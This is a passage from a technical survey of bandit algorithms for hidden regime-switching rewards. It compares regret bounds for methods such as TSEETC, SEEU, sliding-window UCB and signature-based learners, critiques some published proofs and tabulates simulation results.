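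The more serious gap is in the assumptions. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues assume that the belief error shrinks like one over the square root of the time at which the current episode began, and that some estimator of the transitions has an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the pseudo-count. They give two cases in which both assumptions hold, visible states and a finite set of models, but they do not construct an estimator for the general case. The estimator by Russo and colleagues fills much of this gap when the observation model is known and every arm is informative.

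### TSEETC and unknown rewards

Jiang and colleagues claim a √T bound on Bayesian regret for a restless bandit whose arms have separate hidden chains. The learner knows neither the rewards nor the transitions, and their algorithm, TSEETC, starts from a prior distribution over the parameters.

TSEETC represents its uncertainty with Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over sets of probabilities. If the states were visible, the learner could update these distributions by counting transitions and rewards. Since the states are hidden, it considers every possible sequence of states, updates the counts for each, and weights the resulting distributions by how likely each sequence is. Twenty pulls of a two-state arm allow about a million sequences, so the implementation keeps only the most probable ones, but the regret theorem assumes the exact calculation with all of them.

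Each episode starts with a fixed number of exploratory pulls, shared equally among the arms. The learner then draws a model from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that model until the episode ends. Over T rounds, the number of episodes grows as √T (about 1,000 in a million rounds), so exploration adds regret of order √T. It is harder to show that the estimates improve fast enough to keep the regret from exploitation within order √T too.

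The published proof does not show that square-root regret can be reached. Only rewards from the exploratory pulls enter the posterior, so with ten such pulls per episode, a million rounds supply about 10,000 observations. The error after k episodes is then at best of order 1/√(10k). Summed over all the exploitation rounds, this error comes to about 17,000, and the sum grows as T^(3/4).

Jiang and colleagues get √T by summing terms of the form 1/√N as if N, the number of visits to a state, rose in every round. But by their definition, N counts only visits during exploration. Over a million rounds with at most 10,000 such visits, each term is at least 0.01, so the sum is at least 10,000, compared with 2,000 if every round counted. Their algorithm, TSEETC, also explores less than SEEU, which makes about T^(2/3) exploratory pulls, so it would be surprising if TSEETC's total error were smaller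 than SEEU's.

Updating the posterior on every round would remove this mismatch. Bayes' rule allows this because the likelihood stays valid when the learner chooses arms by its belief. The proof would still have another problem, because its confidence sets come from problems with visible states. Suppose an arm leaves one state with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.3, and the prior and starting belief treat the two states alike. The model with the state labels swapped then stays exactly as probable as the true one, so half of the posterior draws swap the two probabilities, however much data the learner collects. Swapping the labels doesn't reduce the reward, but it contradicts the lemma that bounds the total parameter error by order √T.

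These objections concern the proof, and the algorithm may perform better than the proof can show. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm had the lowest regret in every setting. The main test had two arms with two states each and rewards between −10 and 20.

| Arms | States per arm | TSEETC | SEEU | UCB on a sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 580 | 871 | 4,039 |
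| 4 | 2 | 9,968 | 10,253 | 17,690 |
| 6 | 2 | 14,640 | 25,940 | 33,894 |
| 10 | 2 | 39,635 | 42,600 | 54,652 |
| 2 | 4 | 10,080 | 11,652 | 18,953 |

TSEETC's advantage over SEEU ranges from 3% with four arms to 44% with six. In the main test, its regret had a slope close to 0.5 on log-log axes. If each point came from a separate run with its own horizon, the exploration schedule alone could produce that slope, because the number of exploratory pulls grows as √T. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that the algorithm works in practice than that its regret grows as √T.

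### A case where T^(2/3) is necessary

For some hidden-state problems, T^(2/3) is the true rate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, study episodic POMDPs, in which the learner plays T separate episodes of H steps each. Under the single-step revealing condition, one observation is enough to tell the states apart statistically, and regret of order √T is possible. Under the multi-step condition, the learner may need several observations and particular actions to tell them apart, and T^(2/3) is both an upper and a lower bound for algorithms whose regret does not grow exponentially with H.

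Whether square-root regret can be reached depends on whether the learner has to take special actions to get information. Russo and colleagues instead divide the problems into those with fewer states than observations and those with more. The single-step condition does fail when there are more states than observations, but the T^(2/3) lower bound holds even when there are at least as many observations as states.

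The hard example is a combination lock with an added test of the hidden state. The learner first moves through a tree of visible states. One unknown choice at one of the tree's leaves gives a small chance of entering a good hidden state, while every other choice leads to a bad one. To stay in the good state and collect a high reward at the end, the learner has to enter an unknown password, one action per step. At any step it can instead take a revealing action, which gives a noisy signal of the hidden state. That action ends the episode with no reward, so the learner cannot gather information and earn reward in the same episode.

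This construction does not carry over to a regime-switching bandit, because every part of it relies on actions that move the hidden state.

The lower bound also grows as T^(2/3) only over a limited range of T, because a learner can ignore the revealing actions and compare policies by the rewards they earn, which gives √T regret with a constant exponential in H. The smallest problems that the theorem covers have eight states, eight observations, three actions and 28 steps per episode. With a revealing constant of 0.1, the bound for these problems grows as T^(2/3) between about 570,000 and 4 × 10^15 episodes, and as √T after that.

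A similar barrier for chains that the learner cannot influence would need a different source of difficulty. The learner observes its own rewards, so it can always compare two policies by playing both. A hard example would have to contain so many promising policies that comparing them takes too long, even though the effect of the chain's past states fades. The argument by Chen and colleagues neither provides such an example nor rules one out.

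They suggest that √T might be possible again if every short sequence of actions had to reveal the state, but leave this open. Some regime-switching bandits would meet such a condition, including the earlier variant of the running example with a third regime in which both arms give a reward with probability 0.5. The learner cannot distinguish the three regimes from a single reward, but it can from two consecutive rewards, whichever arms it pulls, because the regimes' probability distributions over the four joint outcomes are linearly independent.

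An upper bound of T^(2/3) is not by itself evidence that square-root regret is unreachable. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* proves such a bound for problems where the hidden state is continuous and the learner's actions influence it. The learner acts at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, estimates how past actions affect rewards, and commits to a sequence of actions for the remaining rounds. The rate comes from the same trade-off as SEEU's, and the paper proves no matching lower bound.

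Its benchmark is also weaker than the belief benchmark, because it is the best sequence of actions fixed in advance and so cannot respond to rewards. In a regime-switching bandit, a player following such a sequence can do no better in the long run than the best fixed arm.

### The remaining gap

For a learner that starts without knowing either the rewards or the transitions, the gap between √T and T^(2/3) appears to remain open. Russo and colleagues name this case as future work. Their method depends on knowing the reward probabilities because it infers the regimes from observed rewards, so errors in those probabilities would carry over into the estimated transitions. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) extends posterior sampling to unknown observation probabilities, but it addresses problems divided into separate episodes.

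Several papers from 2026 study closely related problems, but none settles the question. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors, for a learner whose opponent responds smoothly to changes in its policy. The algorithm combines optimism with maximum likelihood and drops a policy early if the data contradict the model it was based on. Similar methods might work for regime-switching bandits, but the theorem does not cover them.

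Li and Stoltz prove bounds for learners with estimated beliefs by widening each arm's confidence bonus to cover the belief errors of earlier rounds. Those learners form their beliefs from contexts, which a regime-switching bandit does not have. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* studies learners that rarely switch arms. Their regret follows directly from how often they pull arms other than the best one. This does not hold for the belief player in the running example, because it earns more than a fixed arm by changing arms with the regime.

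## Learners that assume one best arm or forget old rewards

Many bandit algorithms have no model of the hidden chain. Some treat every arm's payout rate as fixed, and theorists compare them with the best fixed arm. Others allow the rates to change without modelling how, and adapt by discarding old rewards. Theorists usually compare these with the state-aware player.

### One average per arm

Ordinary UCB keeps one average per arm. In a regime-switching bandit the pulls don't affect the regime, so over many pulls an arm's average approaches its long-run value, and UCB settles on the arm with the highest one. UCB takes longer to do this than with independent rewards, because rewards close together in time tend to come from the same regime. If a learner pulls arm A of the running example n times in a row, the variance of its total payout is about 0.97n, compared with 0.25n for independent coin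 flips. The learner needs almost four times as many pulls for the same accuracy, and a bonus sized for independent rewards is about half as wide as it should be.

Settling on one arm is optimal if that arm looks best under every belief that can arise, as the first arm does under the simulation parameters that Zhou and colleagues published. In the running example, both arms average 0.5, and UCB keeps moving between them. UCB tends to leave an arm after failures, but this helps it follow the regime only temporarily, if at all. It leaves an arm only once that arm's average plus bonus has dropped below the other's, so completed stays lower the recorded averages until they are close to 0.5. In the long run, UCB earns about 0.5 per round, 0.159 less than the belief player.

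When pulls do affect the chain, UCB can miss even the best fixed arm. Fiez and colleagues give an example with two arms and two states. Repeated pulls of arm 1 lead to a state in which arm 1 earns almost 1 per pull, while pulls of arm 2 lead to a state in which arm 1 earns almost nothing. A learner that mostly pulls arm 2 therefore gets a reward near zero whenever it tries arm 1 and goes back to arm 2, so its regret is linear.

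The EpochUCB algorithm plays each arm in lengthening blocks and uses a bonus that accounts for random noise and the time the chain takes to settle after a change of arm. After n blocks, regret against the best fixed arm is of order log n for fixed gaps and √(n log n) in the worst case. But each block counts once in this regret, through its average reward, so 1,000 rounds on a wrong arm in one block add no more than a block of ten would. If blocks lengthen steadily, log n blocks on a wrong arm contain on the order of log² n rounds.

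### When one arm is best for good

In *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, Hira, Boone and colleagues study self-degrading bandits in which one arm is best in the long run. Each arm has its own Markov chain, which moves differently depending on whether the learner pulls that arm.

The bias of an arm's state is how much more or less total reward a player would collect by starting in that state and pulling only that arm, compared with earning the arm's long-run average every round. An arm is self-degrading if, given what the learner has observed, the expected bias of its state never rises while the learner pulls other arms. If the arms are self-degrading, no policy can beat always pulling the best single arm by more than a constant total reward, however many rounds it plays.

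One example is a communication channel that works only when it is "on" and tends to stay in its current state, where the learner can't leave until a transmission has succeeded. The channel is on when a transmission succeeds, so its prospects can only get worse afterwards. In the running example, the learner can leave A after a failure, and A's prospects then improve while the learner pulls B, so the condition fails.

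Hira and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-NOM, stays with its chosen arm until the arm's total number of pulls has doubled, so a million pulls of one arm take about 20 stays. An arm's exploration bonus grows with the number of times the learner has switched to it, since the arm may be in an unusual state each time.

Without prior knowledge, no learner that switches this rarely can achieve regret of order log T if it also learns the best arm in every problem of the class. This is because a losing arm might have a small probability ε per pull of entering a state that gives reward 1 forever. The probability that n pulls all miss that state is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below 1/T after about log(T)/ε pulls. For T = 1,000,000, that is about 13,800 pulls when ε = 0.001 and 138,000 when ε = 0.0001. Without a known lower bound on ε, no fixed multiple of log T is enough.

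Giving the learner an upper bound D on the arms' bias spans (plus 1) solves this problem. A jackpot that takes 1/ε pulls to reach on average gives its arm a bias span of order 1/ε, so D limits how rare a jackpot can be. In the running example, always pulling A has a bias span of 3, which is the expected difference in total payouts between starting in regime 1 and starting in regime 2. For a learner given D, Hira and colleagues prove regret of order D²·log T divided by the gap for each inferior arm, and D·√(K·T·log T) in the worst case, where K is the number of arms.

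If the learner doesn't know D, UCB-NOM uses a slowly growing guess f(t), and its regret is of order f(T)²·log T once the guess is large enough. With f(t) = log t, this can take many rounds, since the guess passes 10 after about 22,000 rounds but reaches 20 only after 485 million. For any learner and any horizon T, the general model includes some problem where regret is at least 0.0023·T, or about 2,300 in a million rounds, even when measured against the best fixed arm.

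### Learners that discard old rewards

Ordinary UCB does badly when payout rates change, even if they change only once or twice. After a long stable period, it pulls an inferior arm so rarely that it can take a long time to notice if that arm improves. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove that for any learner whose regret is of order log T when nothing changes, two changes can raise regret to order T/log T. With the constant set to 1, that is about 72,000 in a million rounds. They also show that no learner can guarantee regret of smaller order than √T if such changes are possible.

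Two variants of UCB forget old rewards. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor below 1 in each round, and sliding-window UCB uses only the rewards from the last τ rounds. An older method, Exp3.S, changes Exp3 so that each arm regularly receives a small share of the total weight, which lets an arm that was bad for a long time recover quickly. If the learner knows the number of changes L in advance and tunes its parameters accordingly, all three methods have regret of order √(L·T) against the state-aware player, up to logarithms. The constant for the two UCB variants also depends on the gaps.

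Garivier and Moulines simulated a three-armed bandit over 10,000 rounds. The third arm's payout probability rose from 0.4 to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back in round 5,000. UCB found the improved arm quickly because it had tried that arm so little that the bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the arm that was now best. The windowed and discounted versions lost much less time, though their parameters were tuned to this horizon and number of changes.

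For changes at a constant rate p per round, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of 2·√(log(1/p)/p) rounds. This is about 10 rounds for p = 0.1 and 166 for p = 0.001. Their bound is then of order T·√(p·log(1/p)), which is linear in T.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure the size of the changes instead of counting them. Their variation budget V limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any arm's mean. The lowest worst-case regret against the state-aware player is of order (K·V)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor in K, and restarting Exp3 at fixed intervals achieves it. A variation budget suits rewards that drift slightly every round, where the number of changes would be close to T. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that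 UCB with periodic resets, a sliding window or a discount factor also reaches the best order.

In the running example every switch moves both means by 0.6, so V is about 0.06·T and the formula gives 0.49·T. Always pulling A loses only 0.3·T against the same benchmark.

### Restarting after a detected change

A learner can also test its recent rewards for a change and discard old data only when it finds one. CD-UCB, M-UCB and GLR-klUCB combine a bandit algorithm with such a test, and *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) lists them among the established methods. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees for these methods usually assume that each change is detectable.

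Regimes in the running example are too short for change detection to work well. A detector that is given both payout rates and raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 rounds needs about eight pulls of the old arm to detect a switch, and the average regime lasts only ten rounds. With regimes of 1,000 rounds, the same delay would hardly matter.

Most of these methods need a rough estimate, in advance, of the number of changes, L. If Exp3.S is tuned without this estimate, its regret bound becomes L·√T up to logarithms, which reaches T once there are √T changes. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) removed this requirement with an algorithm called AdSwitch. It rotates through the arms that might still be best, drops an arm when the data rule it out, and re-tests dropped arms at random times. As *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary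 Bandits* (2019) explains, each re-test looks for a change of a chosen size d and pulls the arm about 1/d² times. Large changes are tested for more often because they take fewer pulls to find. After detecting a change, AdSwitch resets all its estimates. *Fast Change Identification in Multi-Play Bandits and its Applications in Wireless Networks* (2022) gives its regret bound as order √(K·L·T·log T).

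Later algorithms ignore changes that don't require a new choice of arm. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, replace L with the number of times a different arm becomes best, again without knowing that number. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, replace L with the still smaller number of "significant shifts". An arm stops being safe once its total shortfall over some interval of n rounds reaches about √(K·n), and a significant shift occurs when no safe arm is left. If a new best arm leads by δ for fewer than about 1/δ² rounds before the old one is best again, that change isn't counted. Their algorithm also satisfies the variation-budget bound.

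This helps little in the running example. With a gap of 0.6, an arm stops being safe after five consecutive rounds as the worse arm, and about 66% of regimes last at least that long, so the number of significant shifts still grows in proportion to T.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the cost of noisy rewards from the cost of watching arms that may have improved. Let Q be the sum over rounds of the largest reward variance of any arm. For a learner that knows Q and V, the best worst-case regret is, within one logarithmic factor, the smaller of T and

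K + √(K·Q) + (K·Q·V·T)^(1/3) + √(K·T)·min(V, √V).

The last term remains even when rewards have no noise, because the learner still has to check on arms it isn't pulling. In the running example, Q is 0.16·T, and the last two terms come to 0.27·T and 0.35·T. Even without noise, if a single learner must handle every value of the budget V, its regret in some problem is at least order (T/K)^(1/4) times that of a learner that knows V.

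This monitoring is much easier than in the worst case when the arms share a regime. In the running example, a switch changes the payout rates of both arms, so the learner can tell from the current arm's rewards when the other arm has become better. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* cites earlier work in which learners reach logarithmic regret for fixed gaps when all arms change at once. Even with such a bound, the regret from each change still adds up if the switching rate is fixed.

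Kim and Yun (2025), in *Adversarial Bandits Against Arbitrary Strategies*, allow arbitrary reward sequences and an unknown number S of best-arm switches. Their first algorithm has a regret bound of order S^(1/2)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) adds change detection to restless bandit algorithms to handle occasional changes in the rules that govern the arms' Markov chains. A regime switch, by contrast, is an ordinary move of the hidden chain under unchanged rules.

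### How often can the regime switch?

A chain that switches with probability p per round changes state about L = p·T times in T rounds. The bound of order √(K·L·T) then becomes T·√(K·p), which is a loss of √(K·p) per round relative to the state-aware player. The table uses two arms and ignores constants and logarithms. Its last column repeats L2, the constant that multiplies the transition error in the belief-error bound.

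| Switching probability | Average regime, in rounds | Dynamic-regret bound per round | The same over a million rounds | L2 in the belief-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.447 | 447,000 | 6,481 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.141 | 141,000 | 7.8 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.045 | 44,700 | 8.0 billion |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.014 | 14,100 | 8.0 trillion |

Always pulling one arm loses 0.3 per round against the same benchmark. The bound is 0.447 at p = 0.1, so it does not guarantee better performance than always pulling one arm. At p = 0.001, the bound is well below 0.3.

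Constants and logarithms move the point at which the guarantee becomes useful. Garivier and Moulines quote the full bound for Exp3.S as

2·√(e − 1)·√( K·T·(L·log(K·T) + e) ).

With two arms, a million rounds and p = 0.001, the bound is about 447,000, ten times the figure in the table. For the bound to guarantee that the algorithm earns more than a fixed arm, p must be below about 0.00045, which means regimes last more than 2,200 rounds on average. The algorithm may do much better than its bound.

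For any fixed p, the loss per round stays constant as T grows. It shrinks only if switches become rarer as T grows. If p falls as 1/√T, there are about √T changes and the regret is of order T^(3/4), up to a factor of √K. For a million rounds, p = 0.001 equals 1/√T, which gives the 44,700 in the table.

Belief-based bounds, by contrast, become weaker as switching becomes rarer, because their constants grow. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies L2 by more than a million and can multiply the constant in SEEU's regret bound by about 10 billion.

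Dynamic-regret bounds are useful when regimes are long, and belief-based bounds show that average regret approaches zero as the horizon grows at a fixed switching rate. In the running example, with regimes of ten to a few hundred rounds and a horizon of a million rounds, neither type of bound guarantees better performance than always pulling one arm once constants are included.

The problem itself does not become harder in the same way. With p = 0.001, a player who knew the parameters and tracked the belief would need about nine rounds to react to a typical switch. This player would lose roughly 0.006 per round against the state-aware player, including losses from occasional false alarms, compared with 0.141 at p = 0.1.

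Dynamic regret can also be a poor guide to designing an algorithm. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that minimizing dynamic regret encourages too much exploration. If an arm's advantage will disappear within a few rounds, a learner can lose more reward searching for that arm than it gains by playing it, yet the benchmark includes the full advantage.

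### What forgetting throws away

Besbes and colleagues describe a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. Using more past rewards reduces noise in the estimates, but older rewards may come from payout rates that no longer apply. To prove their lower bound, they divide the horizon into batches and draw a new good arm at random for each, independently of the earlier ones, so rewards from earlier batches don't help the learner find the current good arm.

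In the running example, the same two regimes keep coming back. With a switching probability of 0.001, a million rounds contain about 1,000 stretches of stable rewards but only two sets of payout rates. A learner that restarts after every switch has to find the better arm about 1,000 times, with no help from its earlier searches. A learner that keeps its old rewards and sorts them by regime gets increasingly accurate estimates of the payout rates, and after a switch it only has to recognise which regime has returned.

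The difference between a learner that forgets old rewards and one that remembers both regimes can be small with two very unequal arms, since a few pulls are enough to tell which is better. It grows with the number of arms, because a learner that has forgotten everything may need to test every arm again. With p = 0.001, √(K·p) rises from 0.045 for two arms to 0.141 for 20. If there are still only two regimes, a learner that remembers both only has to decide which one it is in, however many arms there are.

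Forgetting old rewards also discards information about how regimes follow one another. Suppose the regime in the running example switched with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. A belief player would still average 0.659, because a regime that usually switches is as predictable as one that usually stays. A learner that stays after a win and switches after a loss would pick the right arm only 26% of the time and average 0.356, less than choosing at random. A short memory helps a learner only if it also learns how the last reward predicts the next round's rewards.

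Remembering old rewards also carries a risk. If a new rival brings the shop owner a kind of demand that has never occurred, a model with two regimes will still count every sale as evidence for one of the two old ones. A pricing rule that uses only the last few hundred sales would drop the outdated data without having to detect the change.

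## Acting on a short summary of recent rewards

Some learners choose an arm using a short summary of recent events, such as the last arm and its reward, instead of a belief or a single average for each arm. They learn which arm gives the highest average reward after each summary. Such a learner needs no model of the regimes, and each choice takes little computation. But the best arm can differ between two histories with the same summary, and the learner has to treat them alike.

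### Policies that use only the latest observation

In the POMDPs that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study, the player sees a noisy observation of the current state at the start of each round, then acts and receives a reward. Their algorithm, SM-UCRL, uses spectral estimation to learn the best memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone.

Spectral estimation needs the observations in neighbouring rounds to be independent given the current state, so SM-UCRL analyses the rounds around each action separately. This would fail for a player with a longer memory. Suppose the player took a certain action only when the current or previous observation was high. In the rounds with that action, a low current observation would mean the previous one was high, whatever the state. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so selecting the rounds with one action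 does not create this dependence.

SM-UCRL still cannot pool data from different policies, because the views are distributed differently under each policy. For each action, it therefore uses only data from the past episode in which the learner took that action most often. An episode ends once the learner has taken some action twice as often as in that earlier episode, so the number of episodes grows only as log T. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses a memoryless policy optimistically, as SEEU does with belief-based policies.

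With high probability, the learner's regret against the memoryless benchmark is at most of order √(T·log T). The proof requires the policy to take every action with probability above π_min after every observation. To estimate how often an observation occurs in a state, the learner divides by the probability of the action after that observation, and a probability near zero magnifies any error. The regret bound contains the factor 1/π_min², so halving π_min quadruples the bound.

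However, a larger π_min lowers the benchmark. If the benchmark falls in proportion to π_min, regret against the best unrestricted memoryless policy is of order π_min·T + √T/π_min². The best π_min is then about T^(−1/6), which gives regret of order T^(5/6). For a million rounds, π_min is 0.1 and each term is 100,000. This estimate is optimistic because other factors in the bound also get worse as π_min falls.

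The theorem does not cover a regime-switching bandit in which the "latest observation" is the last reward. It requires at least as many observations as states, and the last reward would have to be part of the state. The running example would then have four states, one for each combination of regime and last reward, but only two observations. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also give a relaxed version that uses later rewards to tell states apart, but it doesn't cover this case either, because the last reward has no effect on what happens next once the regime and the arm are fixed. The theorem would cover a shop owner who saw a fresh signal of demand each morning, such as the number of people passing, before setting the price.

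In the running example, even a learner that matched the memoryless benchmark would earn 0.12 less per round than the belief player. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues reply that stochastic memoryless policies have come close to the optimum in many test problems. They add that a learner could gather data with memoryless policies, then switch to planning over beliefs once its estimates are good.

### The last arm and reward as context

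Jin and colleagues include the last arm in the summary and do not estimate regimes. Their algorithm, LC-UCB (lagged-context UCB), passes the last arm and its reward as context to LinUCB, a standard algorithm for bandits with visible context. LinUCB predicts each arm's reward as a weighted sum of the context's entries, adds a bonus for uncertainty and pulls the arm with the highest total.

The way the learner encodes the context limits which rules it can follow. In the running example, a payout from A raises A's expected reward in the next round, while a payout from B lowers it. If the arm and the reward enter the sum as separate terms, the last reward has a single weight, which cannot be positive after A and negative after B. The best fixed rule that such weights can express is to leave A for one round after each failure and then return, which earns about 0.571 per round. With a separate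 entry for each of the four combinations of arm and reward, the learner can represent the stay-or-switch rule, which earns 0.644. Jin and colleagues allow for this kind of encoding "where appropriate".

Better encoding does not help when the summary itself is ambiguous. Jin and colleagues give an example with four regimes.

| Mean reward | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Regime 3 | Regime 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
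| Arm 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arm 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A reward of 0.4 from arm 1 fits regimes 1 and 2 equally well, but arm 1 is better in regime 1 and arm 2 is better in regime 2. If both regimes are equally likely, even a learner that knows the whole table loses 0.05 on average, whichever arm it chooses. A reward of 0.6 from arm 1 fits regimes 3 and 4 equally well, but this causes no loss because arm 1 is best in both.

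Jin and colleagues divide regret into components, and this 0.05 is part of the loss from the summary, which more data cannot reduce. They bound that loss by the largest reward gap times the probability of misidentifying the current regime from the summary. The bound is loose when several regimes share a best arm.

### Signatures from several arms

The rewards of both arms together identify every regime in the table. Regime 1 gives the pair (0.4, 0.3) and regime 2 gives (0.4, 0.5). Jin and colleagues call such a pair a fingerprint, or signature, of the regime, and add the latest fingerprint to the context.

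A learner can collect a signature all at once or one arm at a time. A website with many visitors can show different versions to two of them at the same moment, so both rewards come from the same regime. The algorithm RP-UCB does this at fixed intervals. A learner with one pull per round has to collect the rewards in sequence, as SP-UCB does, and the regime may change before it finishes. If the regime switches between rounds with probability at most q, the probability of a change during collection is at most q for two arms and (m − 1)·q for m arms.

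Noise is the other source of error. If Γ is the smallest distance between the signatures of any two regimes, S the number of regimes and σ the standard deviation of the noise, a signature collected at once points to the wrong regime with probability at most

(S − 1)·exp(−Γ²/(8σ²)).

In the four-regime table, Γ is 0.2. With σ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.00001. With σ = 0.05, the bound is 0.41, but the true error rate for normally distributed noise is only about 4.5%. With σ = 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 and the true rate for the same noise is 29%.

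### When to take a new signature

A signature goes out of date when the regime changes, and replacing it means pulling at least one inferior arm. Jin and colleagues work out the trade-off for two regimes with different best arms and a probe every τ rounds. If a probe loses at most C and a wrong arm at most Δ per round, average regret is at most about

C/τ + Δ·q·(τ − 1)/2 + Δ·ε,

where ε is the probability that the probe picks the wrong arm. The first term is the loss from probing, and the second comes from regime changes between probes. The best interval is about √(2C/(Δ·q)). With C = Δ = 0.6 and q = 0.01, that is 14 rounds, and the first two terms come to 0.082 per round. With q = 0.1 it is four or five rounds and the terms come to 0.24, not much less than the 0.3 that a fixed arm loses in the running example.

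The adaptive versions, AdaRP-UCB and AdaSP-UCB, replace the fixed interval with three tests. The learner takes a new signature if at least two rounds have passed since the last probe and any of these conditions holds:

- the last reward was at least two standard errors away from its predicted value, which suggests a change of regime
- the scores of the two best arms differ by 0.05 or less
- the signature is about seven rounds old.

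The regret formula assumes an idealised player that already knows which arm to play for each signature. Jin and colleagues leave to future work a regret bound for the full algorithms, including LinUCB's learning.

### How the summaries performed

Jin and colleagues tested the algorithms with 2 to 50 regimes, probabilities of staying in a regime from 0.5 to 0.99, noise from 0.01 to 0.5, and horizons from 500 to 20,000 rounds. For each setting, they drew 128 random tables of mean rewards and ran every algorithm five times on each. The default was ten regimes, a staying probability of 0.99, noise of 0.01 and 20,000 rounds. The table shows average regret against the state-aware benchmark when one of these values changes. AdaRP-UCB controls two units at a time, and its regret is the average per unit.

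| Setting | AdaRP-UCB | AdaSP-UCB | LC-UCB | Discounted UCB | Sliding-window UCB | Best fixed arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 452 | 708 | 1,530 | 1,554 | 1,477 | 4,451 |
| 2 regimes | 343 | 586 | 118 | 1,401 | 1,394 | 2,074 |
| 50 regimes | 469 | 709 | 2,067 | 1,585 | 1,501 | 5,841 |
| Staying probability 0.9 | 1,601 | 2,154 | 2,123 | 2,567 | 3,442 | 4,541 |
| Staying probability 0.5 | 4,008 | 4,517 | 3,625 | 4,378 | 4,953 | 4,572 |
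| Noise 0.1 | 1,330 | 1,444 | 1,254 | 1,542 | 1,507 | 4,492 |
| Noise 0.5 | 3,961 | 4,118 | 2,481 | 1,871 | 2,041 | 4,545 |

With two regimes, one reward usually identifies the regime, and LC-UCB does far better than all the other methods. With 50 regimes, many give similar rewards for the same arm, and LC-UCB does worse than both of the learners that forget old rewards. Jin and colleagues write that their single-unit methods consistently beat such baselines, but LC-UCB does not in this case. The extra regimes barely affect the signature methods, but noise does, and at a noise level of 0.5 discounted UCB has less than half their regret. When the regime lasts only two rounds on average, sequential signatures often mix two regimes, and AdaSP-UCB does barely better than playing a fixed arm.

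In the default setting, LC-UCB's regret per round rose from 0.046 over 500 rounds to 0.077 over 20,000, while AdaSP-UCB's fell from 0.048 to 0.035.

Jin and colleagues also tested the algorithms with parts removed. With a staying probability of 0.95, AdaSP-UCB's regret rose from about 238 to 374 without the signature, and to 377 with probes on a fixed schedule. At 0.5, neither change made much difference. Their search over thresholds suggests that the default tests trigger too many probes. An age limit of 12 rounds beat the default of seven in every environment they tried.

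Another test comes close to measuring the summary loss directly. It compared AdaRP-UCB, on a ten-regime problem, with a copy that received the correct statistic for the problem instead of its usual summary. When the probability of staying in the same regime was 0.95, regret was 189 with the usual summary and 111 with the correct statistic. When that probability was 0.5, regret was 580 with the usual summary and 91 with the correct statistic. The usual summary therefore accounts for about 40% of the regret when regimes tend to persist, and more than 80% when they change quickly.

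One reason for caution about the main table is that the simulations probably used more arms than the text states. Jin and colleagues describe a two-armed bandit with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing between two such arms at random would lose about 3,300 over 20,000 rounds. The best fixed arm should lose less than that, but its reported loss is 4,451, close to the roughly 4,500 that five arms would give.

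The comparison also doesn't include a player that tracks a belief about the hidden state. In the default setting, a player who knew all the parameters and learned each regime one round late would have a regret below 70. Unpredictable switches therefore explain little of AdaSP-UCB's regret of 708, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest a player could avoid by tracking a belief.

### How close a short summary comes to the belief

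Jin and colleagues expect their summaries to work when regimes are sticky and rewards are well separated. Both conditions bring the performance of a short summary closer to that of the state-aware player. However, variants of the running example show that stickiness alone can widen the performance gap between a short summary and the belief player.

| Switching probability | Payout probabilities of the better and worse arm | Last pull only | Belief player | State-aware player |
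|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.680 | about 0.794 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.884 | at most 0.892 | 0.990 |

When regimes last 1,000 rounds, the belief player can combine many noisy rewards, while a player who switches after every failure leaves the correct arm after one in every five pulls of it. If each reward nearly reveals the regime, though, the last pull is almost as informative as the whole history.

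When rewards are noisy, a longer summary closes much of the gap to the belief player. In the running example, a payout from A or a failure from B suggests regime 1, and the other two outcomes suggest the other regime. A player who acts on the regime suggested by most of the last three rewards earns 0.655 per round, only 0.004 less than the belief player. With a switching probability of 0.001, a player who uses the last nine rewards in the same way earns about 0.785 per round.

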